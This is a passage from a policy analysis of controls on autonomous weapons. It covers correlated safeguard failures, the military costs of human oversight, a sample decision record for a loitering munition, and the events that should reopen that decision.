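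The same reasoning applies to a third control. One that misses 20% of wrong targets but uses the same radar brings the joint rate down to 5.1%, while one that misses 50% for unrelated reasons brings it down to 2.9%. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make this argument about methods for keeping AI systems safe. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail in one case in ten billion if their failures were independent, but in 10% of cases if they always failed together. They conclude that a less reliable safeguard can be the better investment if it fails in different circumstances.

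If the munition's operator and no-strike list both rely on the same old survey, and the survey causes both to fail in 5% of cases, the package stops about 93.5% of wrong targets, down from 96% before this correction, and no longer meets the threshold. Giving the operator recent satellite images would reduce this shared dependence.

Nuclear engineers have dealt with this problem for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) warns that redundant digital systems may fail together if they have identical designs or software, or hidden dependencies such as a common power supply. It also says that traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely these failures are, which makes the 5% above the least trustworthy number in the calculation. Instead of estimating the likelihood, the regulator's staff examine what would happen if the common failure occurred.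 A ministry can do the same by assuming in turn that the survey, the radar or the clock is wrong, and asking each time which control would still stop the attack.

A trial should also test the whole package. With 300 seeded errors, it would produce about 6 joint misses if the failures were independent and about 17 if they had the shared cause. That difference is probably large enough to detect, but only if the testers include errors from the shared cause, which they may not have thought of.

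Using AI to check AI needs particular care because both systems may make the same mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), about software that AI models build, defend and test, cites research in which different models' errors became more correlated as the models grew more capable. Target-recognition software may behave differently, but two programs trained on similar pictures of radars could easily share a blind spot, even if they come from different suppliers. Different suppliers are therefore weak evidence that the programs' errors are independent.

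### What control costs a force in war

The military argument against these controls is that an opponent without them will act faster. This is most plausible in counter-drone defence. A spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). The remark was about purchasing, not the decision to fire, but the two are related because delays in buying weapons also leave people unprotected. Chavannes and colleagues note that states with advanced programmes watch their adversaries closely and are reluctant to accept limits.

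ARI, which favours a legal minimum for human decision time, concedes that the case for autonomy is strongest when an enemy cuts communications. In the illustrative figures, 300 of the munition's 1,000 nominations a year occur without a link, and 6 of those are wrong. If the munition could attack anyway, the limits and the monitor's other checks would let through about 279 lawful engagements and 1.2 wrongful ones. Forbidding these attacks would prevent roughly one mistake a year but give up all 279 lawful engagements. To make up the loss, the force would need about 43% more nominations, and the enemy could increase the loss by jamming more often.

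A commander could reasonably object to that, but the count leaves out important things. Without a link, nobody can cancel the attack if the helicopters turn back, and an enemy who knows the munition will continue anyway could exploit that too. The estimate of 1.2 also assumes that the limits fail no more often in jammed areas than elsewhere, which seems optimistic. The rule still looks right for the valley, with its civilian radars, but a ministry could sensibly allow attacks on warships in the open sea to continue briefly without a link.

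Supporters of control argue that weapons without it kill friendly forces and that militaries eventually lose the use of those weapons. The best evidence is the Patriot shootings, which killed three allied airmen and were followed by restrictions that largely took the system out of the campaign. A force that had paid for better controls beforehand might have kept the aircraft and continued using the missiles. Legitimacy is harder to measure, but Chavannes and colleagues describe a growing public intolerance of civilian casualties, which can limit how a government uses a weapon it has already bought.

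Speed is also less useful if the machine is wrong. ARI reports that Maven's image recognition, at first trained on pictures from the Middle East, was little use in Ukraine until developers added satellite images of the area. It also argues that a human check often takes little time, because the person only has to authorise the target, not steer the weapon. This is convincing for a munition that circles for hours, but much less so for the gun.

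Neither side gives much information on what controls cost. The published prices are mostly for weapons, such as the Bullfrog's claimed $10 per kill, the $35,000 Shahed and the $4 million interceptor. ARI puts no price on its 5-second minimum. In the illustrative table, all four controls for the gun cost $1.2 million a year. If the gun shoots down 300 drones a year, the controls add $4,000 per drone shot down, which is 400 times the claimed cost of the shot but still far below the price of the drone or the interceptor. At a base where it shoots down only three a year, they would add $400,000 per drone. Ministries will need to replace these figures with real bids and their own staffing costs. Chavannes and colleagues suggest that like-minded states share the cost of checking the technology, which would help small buyers most.

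The published performance figures, including the cadets' error rates, the Patriot record and the number of pilots saved by the F-16's monitor, come from different tasks, so they can't be multiplied together to predict how a package of options will perform.

### Writing the decision down

The people who chose the controls will move to other jobs long before the munition leaves service. Unless their successors know the reasons for each control, they may remove the one that was covering a weakness. GAO also warns that an undocumented choice lowers confidence in the analysis and looks biased. The record for the munition might read like this.

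| Entry | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Decision | Buy the watched version, with narrow limits, a monitor that forbids dives without a link, and sealed records |
| Rejected options | A version that attacks without a link, which failed a threshold; the confined version, which scored 2 points less |
| Reason | Better evidence after a strike. A two-point shift in the weights would have produced a tie |
| Known weakness | The operator's map and the no-strike list come from the same survey |
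| Conditions on use | Military radars in surveyed areas, with current satellite images on the operator's screen |
| Uses not approved | Towns, unsurveyed areas and any target other than a radar |
| Responsible person | The head of air operations, by name, with power to suspend use |
| Dissent | The legal adviser wanted a new survey before first use |
| Expiry | Twelve months after signature, unless the responsible person renews it |

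The entry for unapproved uses follows a proposal by ARI that every certified system come with a document listing its known failures and the missions it is unfit for. Stating explicitly that a use is not approved is harder to overlook than leaving it off the list of approved uses.

One person should be responsible for the decision even if several officials had to approve it. That person needs the power to suspend the munition and enough staff to follow how units use it. Without these, they would be blamed for problems they could not detect or stop. Any successor should read the record and either sign it again or ask for changes. Commanders remain responsible for their own attacks.

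American law may soon require some of the evidence for such a record. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a draft defence bill from June would require autonomous weapons to allow supervision and intervention, and to keep records of how they selected targets. It would also create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so its sponsors evidently consider control and adoption compatible. On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text negotiated with the House, so the final provisions may differ from the June draft.

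### Events that reopen the choice

A new legal review asks whether the weapon is still lawful. The choice of controls may need another look even when it is, because the comparison rested on assumptions that can fail separately. For the munition, the record could name these events:

- the link is dead for more than 40% of nominations over three months, when the comparison assumed 30%;
- operators catch fewer than 70% of seeded errors in a routine check;
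- an investigation finds one cause that defeated two controls;
- units switch off the monitor, or ask for the same exception three times;
- a supplier offers a control that would remove a known weakness;
- new law or a treaty sets a stricter standard.

Near misses should have their own entry because they give much earlier warning than wrongful engagements. With 20 wrong nominations a year and a package that stops 96% of them, the ministry should expect 0.8 wrongful engagements a year. If the shared survey has reduced the package's rate to 93.5%, it should expect 1.3. One year's count of wrongful engagements is too small to distinguish these rates. But in the same year the package would also stop about 19 wrong nominations, and the logs would show which safeguard stopped each one. If the operator keeps catching civilian radars that should have been on the no-strike list, the list is failing,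 even if nobody has been hurt.

Operators, legal advisers and the independent monitor should be able to start a reassessment, since the programme that bought the munition has little reason to. During the reassessment, the responsible person can restrict the munition to missions the doubt doesn't affect. If the survey is in question, for instance, units could still use the munition against warships at sea, provided the approval already covers such targets.
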